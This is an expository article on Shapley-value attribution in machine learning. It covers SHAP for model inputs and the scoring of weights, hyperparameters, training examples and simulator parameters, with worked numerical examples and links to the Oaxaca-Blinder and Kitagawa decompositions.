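# Shapley-value attribution to model inputs and to model parameters

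## What does a Shapley attribution compute?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the participants who produced it together. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s in cooperative game theory, which studies groups whose members can pool their efforts. A common example is a firm whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. Some employees contribute more alongside others than alone, and the owner wants to know how much of the profit when everyone works to credit to each. Machine learning researchers apply the same rule to trained models. A model combines many ingredients into one number, such as a patient's predicted risk of death, and a Shapley attribution divides that number into scores, one per ingredient. Most people learn of the idea through SHAP, a family of methods and a software package that dates from 2017.

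We can write the model as $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the inputs that describe one case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and $w$ is the weights, the numbers set by training. SHAP is ordinarily run with $w$ fixed and $x$ varying, so the inputs receive scores and the weights do not. Shapley's mathematics does not require this division of roles, so it helps to keep both symbols in the notation.

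### Players, coalitions and the formula

A game in Shapley's sense consists of a finite set $N$ of players and a value function $v$. Any subset $S$ of the players is a coalition, whose members count as present while all other players count as absent. The value function assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition, including the empty one.

Take two players with $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(\{1\})=4$, $v(\{2\})=2$ and $v(\{1,2\})=10$. Together they reach 10, which is 4 more than the sum of what each reaches alone, and the difficulty is whom to credit with the extra 4. Game theorists call the amount by which $v$ rises when a player joins a coalition that player's marginal contribution. For player 1 it is 4 on joining the empty coalition and 8 on joining player 2. Shapley's solution is to average over all the orders in which the players could arrive:

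| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, then 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 4 |

With $n$ players there are $n!$ orders, but many of them put the same set of players ahead of player $i$. Grouping those orders gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

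The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Those members can arrive in $|S|!$ different orders, and the players after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$.

There are simpler ways to score the players. One could take each player out of the full group and record the loss, which gives 8 and 6 in the game above, a total of 14 when there is only 10 to share. Or one could add each player to the empty group, which gives 4 and 2 and leaves 4 unassigned. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, find both shortcuts among the 26 explanation methods that they survey. (Occlusion, which blanks out part of an image and measures the change in the prediction, is of the take-one-out kind.)

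The exact fractions matter too, but seeing this requires a game with at least three players. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game in which players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 7, 11 and 14 alone. The pairs are worth 18 (players 1 and 2), 21 (1 and 3) and 23 (2 and 3), and all three players together are worth 25. The Shapley values are about 5.33, 8.33 and 11.33, which add up to 25. The Banzhaf value, a rival rule from the study of voting, weights a player's marginal contributions to all coalitions equally. It gives 5.75, 8.75 and 11.75 for the same game, which add up to 26.25.

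### What the axioms settle

Averaging over imaginary arrival orders can look arbitrary, since neither inputs nor employees need arrive in any order at all. The case for it rests on four properties, or axioms, that one might want from any fair division:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to everything there is to divide, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
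- Null player: a player who never changes the value gets nothing. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores, $\phi_i(v+u) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(u)$.

Game theorists usually set $v(\varnothing)$ to zero. A model rarely outputs zero when all its inputs are absent, so the efficiency line subtracts $v(\varnothing)$. Lists of the axioms vary a little. The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives only three, because its version of efficiency already covers players who make no difference.

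Shapley proved that his value is the only rule with these properties, and the two-player game shows why. That game is the sum of three simpler games: one worth 4 whenever player 1 is present, one worth 2 whenever player 2 is present, and one worth 4 only when both are. Player 2 is a null player in the first game, so player 1 gets the full 4. Likewise, player 2 gets the full 2 in the second. The players are interchangeable in the third, so each gets 2. By additivity, player 1 gets 6 in total and player 2 gets 4. Every finite game can be split this way (some pieces may have negative amounts), so the axioms determine each player's share in every game.

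The axioms determine a unique attribution only once someone has supplied $v$. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, sharpened the theorem by showing that, to determine the value of one game, it is enough to impose the axioms on that game's subgames and their sums and differences, rather than on all games. His result also takes $v$ as given. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a paper on SHAP for tree-based models, likewise notes that the definition of Shapley values does not depend on which set function measures the importance of a group of features.

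Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) write in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that "machine learning models are not coalitional games by default." A model $f$ takes a full list of input values, whereas a value function $v$ takes a set of players. Shapley attribution therefore requires a rule for turning $f$ into $v$, and different rules produce different games. Chen and colleagues add that the attributions from each rule satisfy the axioms for that rule's game, and they warn against confusing axioms about the game with axioms about the model. For instance, a null player is one whose addition never changes the value of $v$, which need not be an input that $f$ ignores.

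### How a prediction became a game

Researchers applied Shapley values to predictive models for years before SHAP. Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied them to linear regression in 2001, and Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko later applied them to arbitrary models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP, a common framework and new ways to estimate the scores.

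Their construction replaces the inputs of one case with switches. Each switch $z'_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and a mapping $h_x$ turns any pattern of switches back into something that the model can process. The explanation is then itself a very simple model of the switches:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of switches and $\phi_0$ is the output with every switch off. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods produce explanations of this form. Three of them already used Shapley values. The others were LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction; DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's response to an input with its response to a reference input; and layer-wise relevance propagation, a relative of DeepLIFT.

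They then required three properties. Local accuracy means that with all switches on, $g$ equals the model's output. Missingness means that an input missing from the case gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are switched on, its score does not fall. Only the Shapley values have all three properties, and recent work such as *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still relies on that theorem. However, Lundberg and Lee state that the answer is unique "for a given simplified input mapping". This mapping, $h_x$, plays the same role as the choice of $v$ in Shapley's theorem.

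Why is a mapping necessary at all? Consider the model $f(x; w) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_1x_2$. It has no output for the case "$x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is missing". Something must go into the second slot before anyone can do the arithmetic, and the same holds for most models in use, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) and Covert and colleagues both point out. So every Shapley attribution to inputs contains a removal rule, which states what the model computes when a player is absent. Lundberg and Lee's own rule was an expectation,

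$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[\,f(z) \mid z_S\,],$$

the average output over cases that share the present inputs' values. With no inputs present this is the model's average prediction, and the scores lead from that average to the prediction for the case at hand. Because such an average is hard to compute, they also offered approximations that treat the inputs as independent.

An analyst can also replace absent inputs with a fixed baseline such as zero, or with values drawn from the data, either conditional on the inputs that are present or independent of them. Lipovetsky and Conklin retrained the model on every subset of inputs, so $w$ changes from one coalition to the next. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that the removal method can significantly change both the scores and their interpretation.

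Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as SHAP does. In one story, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, a symptom adds 5 if it is counted first and −3 if it is counted second, so each has a Shapley value of 1. In the other story, three men together win one dollar for each correct answer given by the best scorer among them. They have 5, 4 and 0 correct answers, and their Shapley shares are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people about the first story and 52 about the second, and found that the most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the alternatives. This is decent evidence, from small samples, that the averaging rule matches intuition. It doesn't help much in choosing a removal rule, because the meaning of absence is obvious in both stories, where the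 patient has no cough or the man did not play.

### Three choices that define the game

Covert and colleagues describe each method in their survey by how it removes features, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises the results. Using Shapley values determines how the results are summarised. The players in their survey are always features, but Rozemberczki and colleagues list applications in which the players are training examples, owners of datasets or whole models in an ensemble. A Shapley attribution therefore still requires a choice of players, removal rule and explained output, which is the number to be divided among the players.

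The small model above shows how much the scores depend on these choices. With $w = (4, 2, 4)$ and $x = (1, 1)$, the output is 10. If absent inputs become 0, the result is the two-player game from earlier, with scores 6 and 4. Each later row of the table changes one choice.

| Players | Value in place of an absent player | Explained output | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | the output itself | 6, 4 |
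| $x_1, x_2$ | 0.5 | the output itself | 3.5, 2.5 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 1 if the output is at least 3, otherwise 0 | 1, 0 |
| $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | 0 | the output itself | 4, 2, 4 |

All four rows use the same model and case, and all satisfy every axiom. In the threshold row, $x_2$ receives zero attribution because $x_1$ alone crosses 3 and $x_2$ alone does not. The last row divides the same total of 10 as the first, but among the weights.

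The table also shows that "what is explained" is ambiguous, because it can refer to the players or to the output. Two analysts may both report that they explained a neuron, when one divided the model's prediction among its neurons and the other divided a single neuron's activity among the inputs. Covert and colleagues note that removal methods can target a hidden layer or any other intermediate quantity, so the second analysis is legitimate. The terms "players" and "explained output" avoid this ambiguity.

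### The cost of an exact answer

A set of $n$ players has $2^n$ coalitions, since each player is either in or out. The Shapley formula gives every coalition's value a nonzero weight, so changing any single $v(S)$ changes the scores, and no coalition can safely be skipped without further knowledge of the model. That means computing 1,024 values for 10 inputs, and about $6 \times 10^{23}$ for the 79 inputs of a health dataset that Chen and colleagues use. Each value may also take many runs of the model, for example if the removal rule averages over a hundred rows of data. Software therefore usually estimates the scores. One method draws random orders of arrival and averages each player's marginal contributions over them; a single order takes $n+1$ values of $v$ and yields one contribution for every player. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, samples coalitions and fits the linear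 model $g$ to their values by weighted regression.

Which estimator does best seems to depend on the number of players. Chen and colleagues compared several on tree-based models for three datasets. A version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each sampled coalition with its complement converged fastest with 10 and 79 inputs. With 280 inputs, methods that allocate more samples to the players whose contributions vary most did best. Some models allow exact scores to be computed without enumerating every coalition. For a linear model with a fixed baseline, the score of input $i$ is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $b_i$ is the baseline value. For models built from decision trees, an algorithm can use the branches to compute exact scores under a fixed baseline in time proportional to the size of the trees.

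## What can the "parameters" in a SHAP analysis be?

Machine learning researchers usually use "parameter" to mean the weights $w$ in $f(x; w)$, but in work on Shapley values it can also mean an input $x$, a training setting, the SHAP value itself or an option chosen for the explanation. A sentence such as "SHAP ranks the parameters by importance" can therefore be read in several ways, each of which would lead the reader to change something different.

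### Inputs to a simulator

A simulator is a program that imitates a physical or social process, and its users often call the numbers they set before a run its parameters. These numbers are inputs to the function $f$. In *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models*, Habtemariam and Lee (2026) work with two economic simulators, one of an asset market and one of economic growth, and search for the parameter values that make the simulated output fit a reference. Simulator runs are slow, so they train a surrogate, a faster model that predicts the quality of the fit from the parameter values. They then use Shapley values to give each simulator parameter a signed score for its effect on the surrogate's prediction. The surrogate may be a neural network, but its weights receive no scores.

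Writers in this field don't always use one term for simulator inputs. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) uses both "variable" and "parameter" for the same inputs within a single passage. This causes little confusion among engineers, because they know which values they entered.

Simulator users also have a Shapley attribution that is distinct from SHAP, known as Shapley effects. These divide the variance of the output over all plausible inputs, whereas SHAP divides the output for one case. The value function is

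$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr),$$

the part of the variance that the inputs in $S$ account for by themselves. Take the small model from earlier, $4x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_1x_2$, and let each input be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The four possible outputs are 0, 4, 2 and 10, and their variance is 14. The average output is 1 or 7 depending on $x_1$, which gives $v(\{1\}) = 9$, and 2 or 6 depending on $x_2$, which gives $v(\{2\}) = 4$. The Shapley values are 9.5 and 4.5, or about 68% and 32% of the variance.

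Another value function credits $S$ with all the variance that involves any of its members, including their interactions with absent inputs. This gives 10 and 5 for the single inputs here, and the Shapley values are again 9.5 and 4.5. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) notes that the two value functions always give the same Shapley values.

Shapley effects cannot be negative, and they add up to the output variance, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) points out. SHAP values can be negative. For the case $x = (0, 0)$ in the same model, the output is 4 below average, and SHAP gives the inputs −2.5 and −1.5. An engineer would use Shapley effects to decide which input to control more tightly, and SHAP to find out why a particular run came out low. Shapley effects attract interest mainly because inputs can depend on each other. According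 to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), the usual way of splitting the variance does not apply directly to dependent inputs, while *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) reports that Shapley effects remain interpretable.

### Numbers learned from data

Sometimes a simulator's parameters are weights in the machine learning sense, because someone fitted them to data. Zhao, Xie and Luo (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Policy-Augmented Graphical Hybrid Models with Shapley Value Estimation*, model the manufacture of drugs and other products by living cells. In one of their examples, cells in a tank produce citrate while a controller adjusts the feed rate. They consider three kinds of player in the same simulator:

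- Random factors are disturbances that nobody controls. Their scores identify the riskiest steps of the process.
- Policy parameters determine how the controller reacts to the state of the tank. Their scores show which parts of the control rule drive the result.
- Model parameters, which Zhao and colleagues also write as $w$, describe the biology, for example the cells' maximum growth rate. Their scores can guide the laboratory's choice of what to measure next.

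The last use makes sense because this industry often has fewer than 20 observations of a process, so the estimates of $w$ are uncertain. A neural network's $w$ is also fitted to data, but its entries rarely correspond to anything a laboratory could measure, though a developer can still remove or retrain individual weights.

### Hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) treats hyperparameters as the players and explains the trained model's performance on validation data, which is held back from training.

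Wever and colleagues define several games on these players. Their ablation game compares a chosen configuration with a default one. In this game, $v(S)$ is the performance when the settings in $S$ take their chosen values and all others keep their defaults. In their tunability game, $v(S)$ is the best performance that can be achieved by tuning the settings in $S$ while all others keep their defaults.

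The ablation and tunability games can divide credit very differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose the default configuration gives 60% accuracy and a search finds one that gives 82%. Changing only the learning rate to the value the search found gives 80%, and changing only the momentum (a setting that carries part of each training step over into the next) gives 62%. The ablation game then credits the learning rate with 20 points and momentum with 2. But suppose that, with a different momentum value, tuning either setting alone can reach at most 80%, and tuning both can reach at most 82%. The tunability game then gives each setting 11 points. The ablation result explains what this search did, while the tunability result is more useful for deciding what to tune next time.

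Wever and colleagues found this pattern in a benchmark task involving a transformer. In the ablation game, the initial learning rate accounted for most of the improvement. In the tunability game, the learning rate and momentum were equally important and had a negative interaction, meaning that tuning one leaves less to gain from tuning the other.

Wever and colleagues also compare tunability with a variance-based game related to Shapley effects. In their artificial example, two hyperparameters each add 1 to performance when they have the right value. If the first has two possible values and the second has ten, the variance-based scores are 0.25 and 0.09, because a random choice is less likely to hit the right value of the second. Both tunability scores are 1, or 0 if the defaults are already optimal. When they tuned only the two top-ranked hyperparameters in a practical test, ranking by tunability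 led to better results than ranking by functional ANOVA, an established variance-based method. However, tunability requires a search for the best settings for every coalition. Wever and colleagues suggest using surrogates to reduce the computation, and concede that it is not yet clear how a tuning program should use the scores.

### The SHAP values themselves

In statistics, the parameters of a linear model are its coefficients. SHAP values are the coefficients $\phi_i$ in Lundberg and Lee's linear explanation model, $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$, so they are parameters in this sense. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren and Hahn, 2022) writes the calculation as a regression of the outputs of the model being explained on a table of zeros and ones.

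The small model can be fitted by hand. With $x = (1, 1)$ and absent inputs set to 0, the output is 0 with both switches off and 10 with both on. The regression must reproduce these two outputs exactly, so $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 10$. The output is 4 with only the first switch on and 2 with only the second on. Minimising $(\phi_1 - 4)^2 + (\phi_2 - 2)^2$ under that constraint gives $\phi_1 = 6$ and $\phi_2 = 4$, which are the Shapley values. Each is 2 higher than the output with only that input on, because a linear $g$ has no interaction term and the interaction must be included in $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. With more players, the squared errors need unequal weights, and the formula that Rozemberczki and colleagues give puts the most weight on very small and very large coalitions.

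So 6 and 4 are parameters of $g$, while the parameters of $f$ are still 4, 2 and 4. A new case requires a new regression for $g$ but doesn't change the parameters of $f$.

### The settings of the explanation

Pliatsika (2026), in *We need to explain our explanations*, proposes documenting the choices that define a Shapley attribution, such as the reference data and the list of attributes to score, and calls these choices "parameters". They receive no scores themselves, but changing them changes the cooperative game used to compute the scores. Pliatsika argues that this is how one model's output for one person can have several valid but contradictory explanations.

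### Training examples as players

Training examples can also be the players, though they are rarely called parameters. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) call this Data Shapley. In their introductory example, 1,000 patients supplied medical histories for a model that predicts heart disease. The patients are the players, and $v(S)$ is the accuracy of a model trained only on the patients in $S$ and tested on separate patients.

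Data Shapley's advantage over removing one example at a time is clearest when examples overlap. Suppose the data contain two identical records. Adding either one raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, and adding the other has no further effect. Removing just one from the full set leaves accuracy at 70%, so both would score zero under that method. Data Shapley splits the 20-point gain equally, giving each record 10 points.

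Shapley scores for training examples can help find labeling errors. Ghorbani and Zou planted wrong labels in three datasets and found them early by inspecting the lowest-scoring examples first. Scoring each example by the effect of removing it alone worked reasonably well for one of the three models and about as well as random inspection for the other two. They also trained models to predict cancer from the records of 1,000 patients in UK Biobank, a large health database. Discarding the lowest-scoring patients improved the predictions, and recruiting new patients who resembled the high-scoring ones helped more than recruiting at random.

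A player can also be a whole source of data. Ghorbani and Zou scored 22 health centres and found a clearly negative value for Nottingham in predicting colon cancer. They suspect that the population there differs. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in the Nottingham data it did not differ significantly between patients with and without a later diagnosis. Ghorbani and Zou stress that a value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data, so the negative value does not show that Nottingham's records are poor. The value might well be positive if the model were tested on Nottingham patients.

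*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) is motivated by questions of payment, such as how to share profits among people who contributed data or set compensation after a data breach. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes Data Shapley as becoming a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

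### The same formula for every player

The table lists the main kinds of player. "Components" are internal parts of a network, such as neurons, which the Neuron Shapley method scores. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, and they are often shorter than a word.

| Player | Question that its Shapley value answers | Who can act on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | How much did this value move the output for this case? | An auditor, or the person concerned if they can change the value |
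| Token | How much did this piece of text move the output? | The author of the prompt or test question |
| Group of inputs | How much did these values move the output as a unit? | Someone who can change them together, such as a doctor treating blood pressure |
| Component | How much does this part of the network add to the output or to performance? | A developer who can edit or shrink the network |
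| Weight | How much does this learned number add? | A developer who can remove or retrain it |
| Training example | How much does this example add to the trained model's performance? | Whoever collects, cleans or pays for the data |
| Hyperparameter | How much does changing or tuning this setting add to performance? | Whoever trains the next model |

The text around a Shapley formula often doesn't show which row applies, because the formula is the same in every row. The formula and the axioms that usually follow it refer to players, coalitions and $v$. Even the removal rules can look alike. Wever and colleagues define one for inputs and one for hyperparameters in nearly the same notation. In both, members of $S$ take the value of interest and everything else takes its baseline value.

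What changes from one coalition to the next is a better clue to the kind of player than the player's name, which helps only a little. "Maximum growth rate", for example, is a fitted weight in the study by Zhao and colleagues, but another simulator could take it as an input. Ordinary SHAP changes $x$ and keeps $w$ fixed, while an attribution to weights changes $w$ and keeps the case fixed. Data Shapley and HyperSHAP retrain the model for each coalition, so every weight may change. Retraining can also occur when the players are inputs. In the feature selection game that Rozemberczki and colleagues describe, each coalition of inputs gets its own trained model, and the explained output is how well that model fits.

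### Grouping inputs changes the players

An analyst who chooses inputs as the players must still decide what counts as one input. Pliatsika gives the example of systolic and diastolic blood pressure, which an analyst might merge because treatments usually affect both. Another example is a category such as marital status that a model receives as several yes-or-no inputs. If the analyst treats these as separate players, some coalitions will describe a person who is both single and married.

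Merging players can change their combined Shapley value and the values of the other players. In the three-player game from Rozemberczki and colleagues, the Shapley values were about 5.33, 8.33 and 11.33. Suppose players 1 and 2 always arrive together. As a pair they are worth 18, player 3 alone is worth 14, and the full group is worth 25, so the merged player adds 18 if it comes first and 11 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, 14.5, whereas the separate values summed to 13.67. Although nothing about player 3 has changed, its value falls from 11.33 to 10.5.

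*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* uses Shapley values to divide a model's score for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about a video. The players are whole video frames and whole words, numbers or punctuation marks, chosen as the smallest units that mean something to a person. An absent frame becomes black and an absent word becomes blank space. The study covers six models and 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets.

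It then summarises the results in two ways. One adds up the absolute scores of all the frames, all the words of the question and all the words of the answer options, and reports each part's share of the total. The other uses the average score per frame or word. On EgoSchema, a dataset of first-person videos, the two give different pictures:

| Model | Frames | Video's share of the total | Video's share, averaged per player |
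|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 51% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% |

VideoLLaMA3 relies more on video by the first measure and much less by the second. Part of the difference probably comes from the number of frames, since neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing and credit is split between them. The merged game above shows that the total is also not the Shapley value of the video as a single player. The total may be too high for long videos, because errors in the estimated scores do not cancel once their signs are removed.

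The study's main finding is that most models use the video less than the text. For the stronger models, the answer options matter most, often far more than the question. A cruder test, which blanks out one part of the input, partly supports this. VideoLLaMA3 answered 70% of the EgoSchema questions correctly with everything present, 64% without the question, 44% without the video and 22% without the answer options. Evidently the model could do quite well without the question by matching answers to the video. Adding up to 20 wrong options per question increased the contributions of the video and the question, which gives test designers something they can change.

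## When do attributions to inputs and to weights agree?

Merging or splitting inputs still assigns all the credit to the inputs of $f(x; w)$, but credit can also be assigned to the weights. For the small model $4x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ at $x = (1, 1)$, the inputs scored 6 and 4 and the weights scored 4, 2 and 4. Input $x_1$ received all the credit of its own weight $w_1$, plus half the credit of $w_3$, which multiplies both inputs. Each attribution determines the other only under fairly narrow conditions, which even a linear model can violate.

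### A linear model with two baselines

Let $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with $w = (2, -1)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, so the output is $6 - 4 = 2$. If absent players become 0, removing $x_i$ and removing $w_i$ both delete the term $w_ix_i$, so the two games have the same value for every coalition. The Shapley values are therefore $(6, -4)$ for both the inputs and the weights.

Now suppose $x$ describes a customer, and an analyst wants to compare this customer with a typical one whose inputs are $(2, 5)$. Each input's score is its weight times its difference from the baseline, which gives $2 \times 1 = 2$ and $-1 \times -1 = 1$. The total of 3 is the gap between this customer's output, 2, and the typical customer's, $-1$.

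A developer who has just retrained the model might ask how that changed this customer's output. If the earlier weights were $(1, 0)$, each weight's score is its input times the change in the weight, so the scores are $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $4 \times (-1) = -4$. They sum to $-1$, which is the change from the earlier model's output of 3 to the current output of 2.

The second entry is $+1$ for the input and $-4$ for the weight, and both are correct. The weight on $x_2$ is negative, so this customer's lower-than-usual $x_2$ raises the model's output. That weight was zero before the retraining, so changing it to a negative value lowers the output.

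With a baseline input $b_i$ and a baseline weight $w_i^0$, the two scores for term $i$ are $w_i(x_i - b_i)$ and $x_i(w_i - w_i^0)$. They are equal only if $w_ib_i = w_i^0x_i$. This holds when both baselines are zero. It also holds when the baselines shrink the input and its weight by the same proportion, but there is no particular reason to expect that of baselines used in practice.

### Changing the inputs and the weights together

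The analyst and the developer could also combine their questions by comparing the typical customer under the earlier model with this customer under the new one. The outputs are $1 \times 2 + 0 \times 5 = 2$ and $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 4 = 2$, so the output is unchanged even though both inputs and both weights have changed.

We can treat the two inputs and the two weights as four players in a joint game. The players in one product make no difference to the other product, so additivity lets us divide each product separately. Consider a product that goes from $w^0x^0$ to $wx$. If the input changes first, it adds $w^0(x - x^0)$, and the weight then adds $x(w - w^0)$. If the weight changes first, it adds $x^0(w - w^0)$, and the input then adds $w(x - x^0)$. The averages are

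$$\phi_x = \frac{w + w^0}{2}\,(x - x^0), \qquad \phi_w = \frac{x + x^0}{2}\,(w - w^0).$$

Each player's change is multiplied by the average of the other factor's old and new values. In the example:

| Player | Change | Score if the other factor keeps its old value | Score if the other factor has its new value | Score in the joint game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| $x_2$ | 5 to 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
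| $w_1$ | 1 to 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| $w_2$ | 0 to −1 | −5 | −4 | −4.5 |

The scores in the last column add up to 0, as they should, with the inputs contributing $+2$ and the weights $-2$. They differ from the separate attributions in the column before, $(2, 1)$ and $(3, -4)$, even though the baselines are the same. With zero baselines, the joint game splits each term equally between its input and its weight, so the inputs and the weights both score $(3, -2)$.

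### Characteristics and coefficients

Social scientists have divided changes in this way for decades. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973, explains a gap between two groups' average wages. It fits a linear regression for each group and divides the gap into a part due to different characteristics (such as education) and a part due to different coefficients (such as the pay for an extra year of education). Oaxaca interpreted the second part as an estimate of discrimination against women. But differences between workers that the regression leaves out can also affect the coefficients.

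Economists usually take one group's coefficients as the reference when they value the difference in characteristics. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, also give a version that uses the average of the two groups' coefficients. Rearranging its two parts gives the formulas for $\phi_x$ and $\phi_w$ above, summed over the characteristics. Choosing one group as the reference amounts to choosing a single order of arrival. In the customer example, using the earlier weights as the reference credits the inputs with $+1$ and the weights with $-1$. Using the new weights gives $+3$ and $-3$, and the joint game gives the averages, $+2$ and $-2$.

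The averaged version goes back to 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, used it to compare death rates and other rates between populations. According to Oaxaca and Sierminska, her method coincides with the later method only when the outcome is yes-or-no, the characteristics are categorical, and the model is an ordinary linear regression.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, give an example from computing that suits Kitagawa's formula well. A service's success rate falls from 71.4% (50 of 70 requests) to 66.7% (100 of 150) within a minute, although the rate rises at both of its data centres, from 40 of 50 to 45 of 50 at one and from 10 of 20 to 55 of 100 at the other. The overall rate is the sum, over the two centres, of each centre's share of the requests times its success rate, so the formulas for $\phi_x$ and $\phi_w$ apply. They show that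 the shift of requests to the weaker centre lowered the overall rate by 12.4 percentage points, while the improved rates at the centres raised it by 7.6. Zhou and colleagues instead use the number of successes and the number of requests at each centre as the players.

Kitagawa also had a version with a third term for the interaction. For the first product in the customer example, changing the input at the old weight contributes 1, changing the weight at the old input contributes 2, and the remaining 1 arises only because both changed. The joint game gives half of this remainder to each player. Reporting the remainder separately is better for someone who wants to know how much depends on the combination.

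### The whole model as one player

A bank customer whose credit score has jumped may want to know whether their circumstances changed or the bank's model did. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, answer this with a game in which the model is a single player, called the mechanism. The inputs can be another single player or one player each. For linear models, they prove that the scores are the same either way, and their formulas are the ones derived above, with the weights' scores added together. In the customer example, the mechanism would get $2.5 - 4.5 = -2$.

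Combining the weights into one score for the whole mechanism keeps that score from depending on where an input's zero is set. In the first product, the input goes from 2 to 3 and its weight from 1 to 2. If the input is measured from 2 instead of from 0, it goes from 0 to 1. The model then needs a constant term equal to twice the weight to keep its predictions unchanged, and this constant goes from 2 to 4. The input's score is still 1.5, but the weight's score falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and the constant gets the other 2. Switching a temperature from degrees Celsius to kelvins would have a similar effect. The mechanism's score stays the same because it always includes both the weight and the constant.

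Budhathoki and colleagues apply their method to 595 heads of US households surveyed in 1976 and 1982, with a linear model of log earnings for each year. Average log earnings rose by about 9%. They attribute 76% of the rise to the mechanism and 24% to the inputs, mostly the extra years of work experience. They attribute none of it to education because nobody's education changed.

They find the mechanism's share plausible partly because the coefficient for white-collar work fell from 0.43 to 0.26 in a period when many new white-collar jobs were poorly paid. This is unconvincing because a smaller coefficient lowers predicted earnings, while the mechanism's share is positive. Anything that raised pay for everyone would also count towards the mechanism, including inflation if the survey figures aren't already adjusted for it. So we can conclude from the 76% that people with the same recorded characteristics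 earned more in 1982, but not why.

Budhathoki and colleagues also describe a case where the model and the input both score zero, although each change has a large effect. The model changes from $f = x$ to $f = -x$ while the input changes from 1 to −1, so the output is 1 before and after. Whichever change comes first subtracts 2 and whichever comes second adds 2, so each change averages zero over the two orders. Budhathoki and colleagues call such cases contrived, but the example shows that a score of zero does not always mean a change made no difference.

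### When old and new parts do not fit together

Banks face the joint problem on a larger scale when they forecast loan losses. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, consider two runs of such a forecast, prepared for regulators or for a bank's accounts. Between the runs, the loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the models' parameters and code, and the managers' adjustments may all have changed. Analysts usually explain the gap between the forecasts with a "walk", in which they replace one ingredient at a time, rerun the forecast, and credit each replacement with the change it produces. These credits always add up to the gap, but when the ingredients interact, the credits depend on the order of replacement.

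Mei and Lin suggest using the Shapley value instead, which takes 30 extra runs for five ingredients. Averaging over all orders isn't always an improvement, and Budhathoki and colleagues note that if the changes have a natural order, one can follow it.

A more basic difficulty is that many of the extra runs combine old and new parts, which may not work together. In a linear model, any weight can multiply any input, but a new loss model may need a column that last year's loan file lacks, or a manager's adjustment may make sense only under one economic scenario. Mei and Lin recommend merging such parts into one player.

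Alternatively, an analyst can keep them as separate players but place them in a group whose members must arrive consecutively. Averaging over only these orders gives the Owen value. The scores within a group add up to the Shapley value the group would have as a single player. Mei and Lin stress that the Owen value is a different rule for dividing credit, not a faster way to compute the same scores. They advise choosing the groups before seeing any results.

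### Removing an input from a neural network

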